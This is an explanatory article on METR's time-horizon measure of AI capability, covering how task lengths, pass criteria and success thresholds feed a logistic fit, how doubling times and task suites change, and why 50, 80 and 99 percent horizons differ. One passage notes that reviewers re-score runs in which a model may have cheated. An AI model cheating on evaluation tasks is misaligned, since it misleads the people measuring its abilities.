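# How success thresholds and pass criteria change AI time-horizon trends

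## How a time horizon is measured

An AI system's time horizon is the length of task it completes at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. A system with a 50% horizon of two hours succeeds about half the time on tasks that take such a person two hours. The horizon does not measure how long the AI itself runs. An AI is typically several times faster than a human on tasks it completes, according to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a regularly updated page of measurements from METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit that tests AI systems. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) proposed the measure and found that the horizon of leading models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. The paper also extended this trend to estimate when AI systems would handle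 software tasks that take a person a month.

Every such horizon depends on a pass criterion and a success threshold. The pass criterion is the rule that decides whether each attempt at a task counts as a success. The success threshold is the success rate, usually 50 or 80 percent, at which METR reads off the horizon after the attempts have been scored.

### Task length

METR starts with a suite of tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest take a person seconds, such as identifying which of four files is a shell script. Writing a Python script to convert data from one format to another, after inferring the conversion rules from examples, takes 56 minutes. Writing custom code for a graphics processor to speed up a program that tests trading strategies takes eight hours.

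Most of these times come from professionals METR hired to do the tasks, who have about five years of relevant experience on average. They generally get the same instructions and tools as the AI, and METR asks them to finish as quickly as they can. The task length is the geometric mean of the times taken in successful attempts. If one person takes one hour and another takes four, the geometric mean is two hours, while the ordinary average is two and a half. The geometric mean suits this method because the later steps all use the logarithm of the task length.

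The mean excludes unsuccessful attempts. Kwa and colleagues collected 558 human attempts at the tasks longer than about a minute, of which only 286 succeeded. If the people who failed would have needed longer than the people who finished, the recorded lengths are somewhat too short. But the hired professionals lack the background that someone doing the same work in their own job would have, so METR thinks its lengths probably overstate the time such an expert would need.

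That second effect can be large. When Kwa and colleagues timed people on a small set of fixes to METR's own code, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained it. The AI systems succeeded about as often as the contractors' times would predict, and less often than the maintainers' times would. So a two-hour task in METR's sense is best thought of as two hours' work for a new hire or freelancer.

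Some tasks have no timed human success at all. For 21 of the tasks in the 2025 paper, researchers estimated the length instead.

### From runs to passes and fails

To test a model, METR connects it to a scaffold, a program that gives the model tools and manages its steps, and runs it on each task with limits on time and the amount of text it can process. A model can succeed on one attempt and fail on the next, so METR runs each task several times. Kwa and colleagues made about eight runs per task, and METR now makes six.

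A program then scores each run. Many tasks have a clear right answer, so the score is a pass or a fail. Others produce a number, such as how much faster the new code runs, and METR has to set a passing score. For most of these tasks, it uses the target that the human participants were also trying to reach. For a group of eight-hour machine learning research tasks, it uses the average score of people who worked for seven to nine hours.

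The pass criterion is applied when each run is scored, before the curve is fitted. A near miss and a run that made no progress both count as failures. A different criterion, such as whether an experienced programmer would accept the code as it stands, could reverse the score of the same run. METR's reviewers also re-score some runs in which the model may have cheated, again before the fit.

### The success curve

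Models do worse on longer tasks, and the decline is fairly regular once length is on a logarithmic scale. In the 2025 data a straight line in log length accounted for about 83 percent of the variation in average success rates. For each model METR therefore fits a curve:

p = σ(β(ln h − ln t))

Here p is the probability that the model passes a task, t is the task length, and ln is the natural logarithm. The logistic function, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. METR's software estimates h and β by logistic regression, which roughly means finding the values that make the recorded passes and fails most probable.

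When t equals h, the bracket is zero and σ(0) = 1/2, so h is the 50% horizon, the task length at which the curve stands at 50 percent, whatever the value of β. The slope β controls how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The odds of success (the chance of a pass divided by the chance of a fail) are (h/t)^β, so each doubling of the task length divides the odds by 2^β.

Here is an invented model with six invented tasks and six runs at each.

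| Task length | Runs passed | Success rate on the fitted curve | Runs passed under a stricter rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 6 | 97% | 6 |
| 30 minutes | 5 | 89% | 5 |
| 1 hour | 4 | 66% | 3 |
| 2 hours | 2 | 34% | 1 |
| 4 hours | 1 | 11% | 0 |
| 8 hours | 0 | 3% | 0 |

A plain logistic regression on the first column of passes gives h of about 85 minutes and β of about 1.98. As a check, the fitted probability of success on the 30-minute task is σ(1.98 × (ln 85 − ln 30)), or about 0.89. No task in the set is 85 minutes long. The horizon is a point on the fitted curve, and all 36 runs affect where it falls.

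Suppose a reviewer looks at the twelve or so runs that passed on the mid-length tasks and rejects three of them, one each at one, two and four hours. The last column shows the new counts. Refitting the regression to the new marks gives an h of about 60 minutes and a steeper slope, about 2.8. Changing the success threshold, by contrast, doesn't change any marks or require a new fit. Reading the original curve at 80 percent instead of 50 gives a horizon of about 42 minutes.

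The invented model's horizon is 85 minutes even though it once completed a four-hour task, so a time horizon is not the length of the longest task a model can complete. This is a common misreading. Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* describes a model's figure in one place as based on the longest task it can complete, although the same page later explains the fitted curve correctly.

Many tasks come in families of close variants. To keep large families from dominating the result, METR's actual fit, unlike the example, weights each task by one over the square root of its family's size. Nine variants of one task then count as much as three unrelated tasks. The curve is only an approximation, and Kwa and colleagues point out a jump in success rates between tasks that take under a minute and longer ones.

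### From horizons to a doubling time

Each model now has one horizon and one release date. METR plots the logarithm of the horizon against the date for the models at the frontier and fits a straight line:

ln h = a + g × date

A straight line on this scale means exponential growth. The horizon doubles whenever ln h rises by ln 2, about 0.69, so the doubling time is ln 2 divided by the line's slope, g. The doubling time is measured in calendar time and describes growth across successive models, since each model's own horizon is fixed.

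Kwa and colleagues estimate a time horizon of two seconds for OpenAI's GPT-2, released in 2019, and 110 minutes for its o3, released in April 2025. The horizon therefore grew by a factor of 3,300, or 11.7 doublings, in a little over six years, which is about one doubling every 193 days. The fitted line, which also uses the models in between, gives a doubling time of 207 days, or growth of about 3.4 times a year. The doubling time differs with other task suites and starting years.

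If a stricter pass criterion or a higher threshold cut every model's horizon by the same factor, the trend line would move down but keep its slope, so the doubling time would stay the same. The doubling time changes only if the cut tends to be larger or smaller for newer models.

The error bars come from a bootstrap, which estimates how much the result would vary if the data had come out a bit differently. Each round draws task families at random from the suite, with repeats allowed, then tasks within those families, then runs within those tasks, and redoes the whole calculation on the resampled data. The 95 percent confidence interval is the range that holds the middle 95 percent of the results from 10,000 rounds. For the doubling time of 207 days, it runs from 166 to 240 days.

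The intervals for individual models are much wider. But the errors tend to go in the same direction for every model, because a sample with many easy tasks raises all the horizons together. Kwa and colleagues therefore trust the slope of the line more than any one model's horizon. This seems right as long as the tasks come from the same sort of pool, but the slope changed when METR changed the pool.

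### The three suites

The first suite, TH1, dates from March 2025 and has 170 tasks. It includes 66 single-step tasks that take 1 to 30 seconds, so that very old models can pass some of the suite. Another 97 come from HCAST, a collection of software tasks that take from one minute to 30 hours, and the last seven are the eight-hour research tasks mentioned above. Only 14 tasks in the suite take eight hours or longer.

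In January 2026 METR replaced it with TH1.1. METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and revised 53, for a total of 228, and moved the tests to different software. Some of the old tasks had confusing instructions or faulty scoring, or were easy to cheat on. The number of tasks of eight hours or more rose to 31, but METR had measured human times for only five of them and estimated the other 26. These estimates matter more as models improve, because the long tasks determine where a strong model's success curve falls.

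The table gives 50% horizons in minutes for five models on both suites, with 95% intervals for the newer suite. OpenAI made the two GPT models and o3, and Anthropic made the Claude models. All the values predate METR's March 2026 correction.

| Model | TH1 | TH1.1 | Interval on TH1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023 version) | 5.4 | 3.5 | 1.6–6.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 60 | 32–106 |
| o3 | 94 | 121 | 74–201 |
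| GPT-5 | 138 | 214 | 117–480 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 320 | 170–729 |

The old model's estimate fell and the newer models' estimates rose, so the trend line became steeper. METR attributes these shifts mainly to the tasks, which it thinks come from a slightly different distribution of difficulty, and partly to random variation between runs. The change of software mattered less, though GPT-4o and o3 scored significantly better under the old setup. The additional long tasks narrowed the confidence intervals. With TH1.1, the upper limit for Claude Opus 4.5 fell from 4.4 to 2.3 times the estimate.

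That improvement did not last long. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours, with an interval of 5.3 to 66 hours (Cotra, 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*). Cotra, who works at METR, does not take the 12-hour estimate literally, partly because the longest tasks are few and their lengths are often guesses. Lee (2026), in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*, explains that a suite can only bracket a model's ability if it contains tasks the model fails as well as tasks it passes, and Opus 4.6 was solving some of the hardest tasks METR had. With so few failures among the long tasks, the fitted curve can shift far to the right and still match most of the data. The data constrain the lower limit more tightly, so the interval extends much further above the estimate than below it.

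METR's *February 2026 progress report* acknowledges that the shortage goes back to the design of the first suite, whose tasks mostly took contractors eight hours or less. In May 2026, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, at the upper edge of the range, and noted that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the current suite. A TH1.1 figure above 16 hours is good evidence that a model is strong but poor evidence of how strong. Doubling times that rely on such figures are unreliable for the same reason.

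METR introduced its next suite, TH2, on 20 November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which reports how well publicly available models do work that could speed up AI research. The update added tasks with far longer estimated lengths than those in the original suite, and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarizes an MIT Technology Review article. METR's own staff judged some of the work it tested, such as evaluations that models had designed, which no simple program could score.

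*AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) gives a rough indication of how long the newest horizons are. It cites a report in The Information that models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a human about a work week. That would be around 40 hours, well past the point where TH1.1 stopped being reliable. But the figure is third-hand and rounded, and "can finish" leaves the success rate unspecified.

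## What a 50 or 80 percent success rate means

If a model's success curve is at 80 percent for tasks that take a person an hour, the model may always solve four-fifths of those tasks and never solve the rest. Or it may be able to solve all of them but fail on one attempt in five. The curve looks the same in both cases because the regression uses only the number of passes and failures at each task length.

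Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, give a definition of the success curve that makes this explicit:

p(t) = E[Y | T = t]

Here T is the task length, Y is 1 if a run passes and 0 if it fails, and E is the average over all tasks of length t and over repeated runs on each. Neither this average nor the horizon derived from it depends on how the passes are spread among the tasks.

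### Reliable on some tasks or unreliable on all

Real models fall between these two cases. METR tested GPT-5 on tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and 3 hours, a range that includes the model's 50 percent horizon of a little over two hours. GPT-5 passed every run on about a third of these tasks, failed every run on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If it passed half its runs on the mixed tasks, its overall success rate was about 1/3 + 1/6, or 50 percent.

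The thirds are approximate, partly because METR runs each task only a few times. A model that solves a task on 90 percent of attempts has a 53 percent chance of passing six times in a row. GPT-5 would therefore probably fail some of the tasks it always passed if it attempted them more times, and it may sometimes solve a few that it always failed.

Kwa and colleagues saw a sharper split in their small test on fixes to METR's own code, where staff graded each attempt from 0 to 1. The newer version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 1 on all five attempts at one fix and 0 on every attempt at four others. Its results varied only on the sixth fix, where it averaged 0.45.

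The table compares two invented models on hour-long tasks. The all-or-nothing model solves the same 80 percent of tasks on every attempt and never solves the rest. The hit-and-miss model solves each task on 80 percent of attempts. Whether this difference matters depends on what a user can do about a failure.

| Chance of success on a randomly chosen task | All-or-nothing model | Hit-and-miss model |
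|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 80% | 80% |
| Up to three attempts, with a reliable check after each | 80% | 99.2% |
| The same task done correctly five days in a row | 80% | 33% |

Someone who can check the work and try again should prefer the hit-and-miss model, which fails three times in a row on fewer than one task in a hundred. Without the check, the user has three attempts and no way to know which one is right. Checking can also be quick. METR's staff took an average of three and a half minutes to grade an attempt at one of those fixes to their own code, while outside contractors took eight.

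The all-or-nothing model is better for recurring work that nobody will check. A user can try it once on each job, then assign it only the jobs it got right. With the hit-and-miss model, one result in five will be wrong however carefully the user chooses the jobs.

Retries raise GPT-5's success rate a little. If it passes the tasks with mixed results half the time, three checked attempts raise its overall success rate from 50 to about 63 percent. More attempts can't raise it above 67 percent, because the model fails a third of the tasks every time. A 50% horizon of two hours therefore doesn't mean that a user can get any two-hour task done by running the model a few times.

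### Typical tasks and randomly drawn tasks

The tasks GPT-5 always failed took people roughly as long as the ones it always passed, so they must have been harder for the model than their length suggests. This variation is the basis of a reanalysis of METR's data from February 2026, *(Updated) METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*, which claims that METR's 80% horizons are about ten times too long. The argument has five steps:

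1. Tasks of the same length differ greatly in how hard they are for AI. By the reanalysis's estimate, a task one standard deviation harder than average for its length is as hard as an average task 4.7 times as long. At two standard deviations the factor is about 22.
2. An 80 percent success rate on hour-long tasks can therefore refer to a task of typical difficulty for its length, or to a task drawn at random from all the hour-long ones.
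3. Above 50 percent, the rate for a random task is lower than the rate for a typical one. If a model solves the typical task 80 percent of the time, an easier task can add at most 20 points, but a harder one can take away up to 80.
4. A user usually doesn't know whether a given task is typical, so the horizon for random tasks is the useful one.
5. METR's method has no term for differences in difficulty between tasks of equal length, so its horizons describe typical tasks. At 80 percent they are too long.

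To illustrate the third step, suppose a model has a 50% horizon of two hours and a slope of 2 on tasks of typical difficulty. Its odds of success on a typical one-hour task are (2/1)², or 4 to 1, which is an 80% chance. Now suppose only a third of the tasks at each length are typical. Another third are as hard as typical tasks five times as long, and the remaining third are as easy as typical tasks one fifth as long.

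The model's success rates on these three kinds of hour-long task are 80, 14 and 99 percent, which average 64 percent. The average reaches 80 percent only for tasks of about 27 minutes. The model's 80% horizon is therefore 60 minutes for typical tasks and about 27 minutes for random ones. On two-hour tasks, the rates are 50, 4 and 96 percent, which average 50 percent, so the 50% horizon is two hours under both definitions.

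The gap between the 80 percent horizons for random and typical tasks depends heavily on how much difficulty varies. If hard and easy tasks differ from typical ones by a factor of 20 instead of 5, the 80 percent horizon drops to about 7 minutes for random tasks but stays at an hour for typical ones.

For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the reanalysis gives an 80% horizon of 21 minutes on typical tasks and 0.8 minutes on random ones, while METR had reported about 15 minutes. For the newest model in the original version of the analysis, probably Claude Opus 4.5, it gave about 110 minutes on typical tasks and 5 minutes on random ones, while METR reported 42 minutes. METR's figures are below the typical-task values in both cases, which suggests that something is wrong with the fifth step.

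In the comments, a METR researcher explained that when METR fits the curve, the data near one hour include every run on every task of about that length, easy or hard. METR never calculates a typical difficulty, so it has no typical-task horizon to report. A statistician who works with METR agreed, and added that the variation in difficulty is reflected in the shape of the curve. In the invented example, a single curve fitted to all three kinds of task would have a slope of roughly 1 instead of 2, and its 80% horizon would be close to the correct 27 minutes.

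The reanalysis's author conceded that it was wrong to call METR's figures typical-task horizons, but doubted that they were random-task horizons either, since METR never explicitly averages over task difficulty. METR's reply seems right. Nguyen and Fithian's definition is an average over random tasks of a given length, and an ordinary regression on all the runs estimates that average if the true curve is close to logistic.

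This leaves the first step, the size of the variation. The statistician agreed that random tasks are the right basis and had used them to build a separate model from METR's first suite. For recent leading AI models, it produced 80% horizons about twice as long as METR's. Part of this increase is unrelated to the 80% level, because the statistician's 50% horizons were often somewhat longer too. Still, two analysts who agreed on the definition and worked from similar data produced estimates that differed roughly twentyfold.

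The statistician guessed that the difference comes from tasks whose lengths METR estimated without timing anyone. The reanalysis treats every length as exact. If METR guesses two hours for a task that would take six, an AI's failures on it look like evidence that two-hour tasks vary widely in difficulty. Such errors seem common. The statistician recalled hearing that, for some tasks with both an estimated and a measured time, only about 60 percent of the estimates were within a factor of three of the measured time. The statistician's own model handled the tasks with estimated lengths separately and calculated horizons only from the timed ones.

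The reanalysis's author found this explanation plausible, and thought that modeling the uncertainty in task lengths with the public data would depend mostly on the analyst's prior assumptions. The claim that METR's 80% horizons are ten times too long is therefore not a valid criticism of METR's method. It could still be partly right about the models if task difficulty varies as much as the reanalysis estimates, but poor length estimates could produce much of the same pattern.

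Some of these horizons also fall in a range where task length is a poor guide to difficulty. Nguyen and Fithian find that METR's tasks get hardly any harder for AI as the time they take humans rises from 2 to 30 minutes. In that range, a change of a few percentage points in a model's success rate can raise or lower its 80% horizon several-fold. Horizons of 5 and 15 minutes, for example, may therefore reflect very little difference in ability.

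### Why METR uses 50 percent

The 50% horizon avoids most of this dispute, since its typical-task and random-task versions are the same if difficulty varies evenly in both directions. Kwa and colleagues adapted it from item response theory, a set of statistical methods for analysing exams. These methods place students and questions on one scale, where a student whose ability equals a question's difficulty has a 50% chance of answering it correctly. Exam analysts have to estimate difficulty from the students' answers, but METR measures it by the logarithm of the time humans take on a task. A model's ability then corresponds to a length of time, which is the 50% horizon. Horizons at other success rates also depend on the slope of the fitted curve.

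Thomas Kwa and colleagues added the 80% horizon to check whether choosing a 50% threshold had affected the growth trend. In a January 2026 note for METR, Kwa described the 80% horizon as something of an afterthought and warned that it isn't an independent measurement. The fitted curve has only two adjustable numbers, so better results on very long tasks can change the success rate it predicts on short ones.

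Suppose a new version of the invented model with six tasks gets one more pass on the four-hour task and one more on the eight-hour task, with everything else unchanged. When the curve is refitted, the 50% horizon rises from 85 to about 110 minutes. But the curve is also flatter, so the 80% horizon falls from 42 to about 38 minutes, even though the new version did at least as well on every task. Kwa recommends a more flexible curve for anyone who wants to measure higher success rates and has enough tasks to fit one.

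METR also has a substantive reason to care about a 50 percent success rate. Kwa and colleagues could not rule out that a system able to do month-long tasks would transform society, or be capable of catastrophic harm, even if it failed half the time. A 50 percent success rate may be enough for someone who can try repeatedly and needs to succeed only once.

### Why METR reports no 99 percent horizon

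Measuring a 99 percent success rate takes many tasks because the model fails only about one in a hundred. Kwa estimates that it would take about 300 highly varied tasks in each band of task lengths. On 300 tasks, a model with a true success rate of 95 percent would fail about 15 and one with a true rate of 99 percent about 3, which is enough of a difference to tell them apart. On 30 tasks, the 95 percent model would have a 21 percent chance of failing none. METR's TH1.1 suite has only 228 tasks across all lengths.

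Extra runs are a poor substitute for extra tasks. Ten runs on each of 30 tasks also produce 300 results, but if the model nearly always passes or nearly always fails a given task, those results contain little more information than the first 30 did. The 30 tasks may also not include the kind that the model would fail in actual use. This is why Kwa asks for varied tasks as well as a large number of them.

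Measuring a 99 percent horizon would also require almost perfect scoring. If 2 percent of the tasks are broken or unfair, no model can score above 98 percent, and every model's measured 99 percent horizon is zero. The same defects would hardly change a 50 percent horizon.

Finally, the tasks would have to be very short. METR notes that short tasks are harder to design and harder to get reliable human times for. One could read a 99% horizon off an existing curve, but the result would depend almost entirely on the assumption that the curve is logistic. For the 85-minute invented model, the 99% horizon would be about 8 minutes, although the shortest task in that set takes 15.

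### Is 50 percent too low a bar?

In May 2026, after METR added Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus objected in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that 50 percent is an arbitrary and low standard. He regards unreliability as the key problem with generative AI and argues that a graph requiring only 50 percent success does not address reliable performance. METR has no data at 95 or 99 percent, so nobody knows whether the trend continues there. In response to the worry that Mythos had outgrown METR's tasks, Marcus wrote that this was true only at 50 percent, and that the same tasks would leave plenty of room if METR required 80 or 95 percent.

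METR concedes much of this. Kwa warns in a note for METR that a 50% horizon does not mean people can delegate all shorter tasks to the model. He thinks that where errors are costly and the work is hard to check, some tasks need a success rate of at least 98% to be worth automating. A reader replying to Marcus similarly said that a developer who reviews everything and discards the failures can get a lot out of a system that works half the time, while a company that sends the output straight to customers cannot use it.

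The 50% horizon carries some information about reliability. The invented model with a 50% horizon of 85 minutes has a 66 percent success rate on hour-long tasks. If its successor has twice the horizon and the same slope, that rate rises to about 89 percent, and failures fall by two thirds. As long as the slope stays the same, a longer 50% horizon means fewer failures on every shorter task. Fifty percent is an arbitrary standard of usefulness, but it is the point on the curve that METR can measure best.

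Marcus has a stronger point about the missing data. METR expects horizons at higher success rates to follow a similar trend because the 50% and 80% horizons have done so. But both horizons come from the same two-parameter curve, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between two separate measurements would be. It also gives no information about the rare failures that matter at 99%.

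His point about the remaining room on METR's tasks is partly right. An 80% horizon is shorter than a 50% one, and METR has more tasks at the shorter lengths. But the 80% horizon also becomes less certain when a model fails too few long tasks to fix the position and slope of its curve. A 95% horizon would need far more tasks than METR has at each length and almost no scoring errors, so the shortage would be of short, error-free tasks instead of very long ones.

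Some evidence at the 80 percent threshold now comes from outside METR's suite and supports Marcus's doubts. Naam reports in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that the 80 percent horizon on OpenAI's internal tasks grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolations from METR's chart predicted.

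## Why the 80 percent horizon is shorter, and by how much

Models succeed less often as tasks get longer, so the 80% horizon is always shorter than the 50% horizon. The gap depends on how steeply the success curve falls. In METR's estimates for leading models, the 50% horizon has been from 4 to more than 10 times as long as the 80% horizon, and much of that range may come from how METR fits the curve.

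### From the slope to the ratio

On METR's curve, the odds of success on a task of length t are (h/t)^β, where h is the 50% horizon and β is the slope. A success rate of 80 percent means odds of 4 to 1. Setting (h/t)^β equal to 4 and solving for t gives the 80% horizon:

80% horizon = h × (1/4)^(1/β)

Dividing h by this gives the horizon ratio:

50% horizon ÷ 80% horizon = 4^(1/β)

The 50% horizon, h, cancels out, so the ratio depends only on the slope, β. Models with horizons of ten minutes and ten hours have the same ratio if their curves are equally steep. In a March 2026 note on its modelling, METR gives the horizon for any other success rate p as h × (1/p − 1)^(1/β).

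| Slope β | Factor by which the odds fall when task length doubles | Horizon ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 2.00 | 4.0 | 2 |
| 1.00 | 2.0 | 4 |
| 0.86 | 1.8 | 5 |
| 0.60 | 1.5 | 10 |

When the curve is shallow, a small change in slope has a large effect on the ratio of the 50 percent horizon to the 80 percent horizon. Lowering the slope from 0.86 to 0.60 doubles the ratio. The invented 85-minute model had a ratio of 2 and a slope of 1.98, much steeper than any slope METR has found for a leading model.

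Published slopes can mislead because analysts use different logarithms of task length. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?*, which applies the method to other benchmarks, gives an average slope of roughly 0.6 on METR's first suite. The post measures task length in doublings, since one of its examples equates a slope of 0.25 with a 1.28-fold change in the odds per doubling, and e^0.25 is 1.28. Dividing by ln 2, or 0.69, converts the average slope to 0.87 in natural logarithms, which makes the 50 percent horizon about 5 times the 80 percent horizon. Treating 0.6 as a natural-logarithm slope would give a ratio of 10 instead.

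METR also uses that slope of 0.25 as a cut-off. If more than half the models on a benchmark have slopes below it, METR considers task length too weakly related to success for a time horizon to be meaningful. At the cut-off, the 80% horizon would be 47 times shorter than the 50% horizon.

### A constant failure rate

The formula 4^(1/β) holds only if the success curve is logistic. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposes a simpler curve. Toby Ord, who works on AI governance at Oxford, supposes that a model has the same chance of failing in each minute of a task, with minutes measured in human working time. The success rate then decays like a radioactive isotope:

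p = (1/2)^(t/h)

The 50% horizon is the model's half-life. Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success, so a model that succeeds on 80 percent of one-hour tasks succeeds on 64 percent of two-hour tasks and 51 percent of three-hour tasks. The 80% horizon is therefore a little under a third of the 50% horizon. The exact ratio of the 50% horizon to the 80% horizon is ln 0.5 / ln 0.8, or about 3.1, and it is the same for every model because the curve has no adjustable slope parameter.

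Ord's explanation is that long tasks consist of many steps, and a model that fails any one of them fails the task. If that is right, current models are poor at recovering from their own mistakes. Ord drew exponential curves, which have one adjustable number, over METR's data for six models. Without running a formal comparison, he judged that they fit about as well overall as the logistic curves, which have two, though better for some models and worse for others. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, then the best model, METR estimated a 50 percent horizon of 59 minutes and an 80 percent horizon of 15 minutes. Ord considered that ratio of 3.9 close enough, given the noise, to the 3.1 that an exponential curve implies.

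People don't seem to follow this curve. In METR's data, they succeeded about 50 percent of the time on tasks of an hour and a half. With a constant failure rate, their success rate would be 6 percent at six hours and 0.4 percent at twelve, but it was above 20 percent on the longest tasks. This may be because people are better than AI at repairing earlier mistakes. Ord points out that the human data also combine people of different ability, which would flatten the curve even if each person failed at a constant rate.

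Something similar can happen with AI if some tasks carry a higher risk of failure per minute than others. A model may fail at a constant rate on each kind of task, but its average success rate across all tasks falls more slowly at long lengths, because most of the remaining successes are on the lower-risk tasks. This always pushes the ratio above 3.1. So a measured ratio of 5 is compatible with Ord's mechanism on individual tasks, even though it contradicts his curve for the suite as a whole.

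### The Weibull curve and the 99 percent horizon

A Weibull survival curve allows the failure rate to change as a task goes on:

p = (1/2)^((t/h)^k)

This is Ord's curve when k is 1. When k is below 1, the risk per minute declines, so a model that has got through the first hour is less likely to fail in the next minute than it was in the first. The horizon ratio is 3.1^(1/k). Gus Hamilton fitted this curve to METR's data, and METR later tested it.

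The table applies all three curves to an invented model with a 50% horizon of two hours. Setting β to 0.861 in the logistic curve and k to 0.704 in the Weibull curve gives both a horizon ratio of 5.

| | Constant failure rate | Logistic | Weibull |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% horizon | 39 minutes | 24 minutes | 24 minutes |
| 90% horizon | 18 minutes | 9 minutes | 8 minutes |
| 99% horizon | 104 seconds | 35 seconds | 18 seconds |
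| Success rate on eight-hour tasks | 6% | 23% | 16% |

The logistic and Weibull curves agree exactly at 50 and 80 percent, but at 99 percent the logistic horizon is twice as long as the Weibull horizon. A constant failure rate gives a 99% horizon three times as long as the logistic one and about six times as long as the Weibull one.

### Measured ratios

The table gives the 50% and 80% horizons METR first published for five models on TH1. These differ by up to a few minutes from METR's later recalculation. The values for Claude Opus 4.6 are from TH1.1 after METR's correction of March 2026. Its 80% horizon is the unadjusted value, calculated from an adjusted figure of 76 minutes that METR described as 9 percent higher.

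| Model | Suite | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | Horizon ratio | Implied β |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | TH1 | 59 min | 15 min | 3.9 | 1.01 |
| Claude Opus 4 | TH1 | 80 min | 20 min | 4.0 | 1.00 |
| o3 | TH1 | 92 min | 20 min | 4.6 | 0.91 |
| GPT-5 | TH1 | 137 min | 25 min | 5.5 | 0.81 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | TH1 | 289 min | 27 min | 10.7 | 0.58 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | TH1.1, corrected | 719 min | about 70 min | 10.3 | 0.59 |

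The ratio more than doubles between the first model and the last. The largest jump comes with Claude Opus 4.5, whose 50% horizon was twice GPT-5's while its 80% horizon was only two minutes longer. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* concluded that the model's advantage lay mainly in longer tasks. If the curve were well measured, this would mean that the newest models can attempt much longer work but are hardly more dependable on short work.

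The curve was not well measured. The 95% interval for Opus 4.5's 50% horizon ran from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes, and Thomas Kwa wrote in a note for METR that he had no idea whether the true value was 3.5 or 6.5 hours. GPT-5's intervals were about 1 to 4.5 hours for the 50% horizon and 8 to 65 minutes for the 80% horizon. Every TH1 80% horizon in the table also falls between 2 and 30 minutes, the range in which Nguyen and Fithian found that longer tasks are hardly any harder for AI.

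Changing the tasks can change the ratio between a model's 50% and 80% horizons. On TH1.1, Claude Opus 4.5's 50% horizon rose to 320 minutes. The February 2026 reanalysis quoted METR's 80% horizon of 42 minutes for what was probably the same model. If so, its ratio fell from 10.7 to 7.6 when METR replaced the task suite.

For Claude Mythos Preview, a ratio would mean very little, because its 50% horizon is at the edge of what the suite can measure.

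In its post on other domains, METR reported that the slope on its first suite was consistent across models of different ability, all from early 2025 or before. On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, the slope became shallower as models approached the maximum score, because the best models did almost as well on long questions as on short ones. Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 are in a similar position on METR's suites. Their curves may therefore be shallow because the suites contain too few tasks long enough to make them fail.

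### How short tasks distort the curve

Because two numbers fix the whole curve, a strong model's failure on a very short task can raise its 50% horizon.

Suppose a stronger version of the invented model passes all six runs on each of the 15-minute, 30-minute and one-hour tasks, five of six at two hours, four at four hours and three at eight hours. A plain logistic regression gives a 50% horizon of about 7 hours and an 80% horizon of about 3 hours. If one run on the 15-minute task changes from a pass to a fail, the headline 50% horizon rises to just over 10 hours, even though the model's record is worse, while the 80% horizon falls to about 2 hours. Changing that one run out of 36 raises the ratio of the 50% horizon to the 80% horizon from 2.3 to 4.9.

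This happens because the regression penalizes confident predictions that turn out wrong. With a 50 percent horizon of 12 hours and a slope of 1, the predicted failure rate on one-minute tasks is about one in 720. A single failure on such a task adds as much to the penalty as nine or ten failures on 12-hour tasks, where the predicted failure rate is 50 percent. The regression can reduce this penalty by flattening the curve. At the slope of 0.59 implied by Opus 4.6's horizons, the predicted failure rate on one-minute tasks is 2 percent.

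Flattening the curve also raises the predicted success rates for very long tasks. But TH1.1 has no tasks longer than 30 hours, so almost nothing in the data contradicts those predictions.

METR recalculated Claude Opus 4.6's horizons as if it had passed every run on tasks shorter than 15 minutes. Although this is strictly better than its actual performance, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. Its 80% horizon nearly doubled, to over two hours, so the ratio of the 50% horizon to the 80% horizon fell from 10 to less than 4.5. No other model METR tried this on had a substantial drop in its 50% horizon, probably because Opus 4.6's horizon was closest to the length of the longest tasks in the suite.

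The altered figures aren't simply the correct ones, because models do sometimes fail very easy tasks, and users have good reason to care about that. But those failures are evidence about tasks that take a few minutes, and including them in the logistic fit also lowers the predicted success rate on tasks of an hour or two, on which the model may have done well.

METR's fit may also give some failures too much weight. It treats repeated runs on one task as independent, but Nguyen and Fithian find that they are strongly correlated. In METR's data, a model's runs on a task all had the same outcome in 83 percent of cases, compared with about 60 percent if the runs had been independent. If a short task has faulty instructions, six failures on it are little more evidence than one, but the fit counts each of them in full.

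### METR's correction of the fit

Until 3 March 2026, a mistake in METR's calculation made every curve too shallow. The regression included a penalty proportional to β². Statisticians often add such a penalty, called regularization, to keep a fit from producing extreme values. It had no good justification here, and METR effectively removed it by making it 10,000 times weaker relative to the data.

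The penalty tended to shorten the 50% horizons of weak models and lengthen those of strong ones. The correction lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20 percent, and the estimate for Opus 4.6 fell from about 14.5 hours to 12. The 80% horizons had generally been too short before the correction, and earlier models' 80% horizons were affected more than their 50% horizons.

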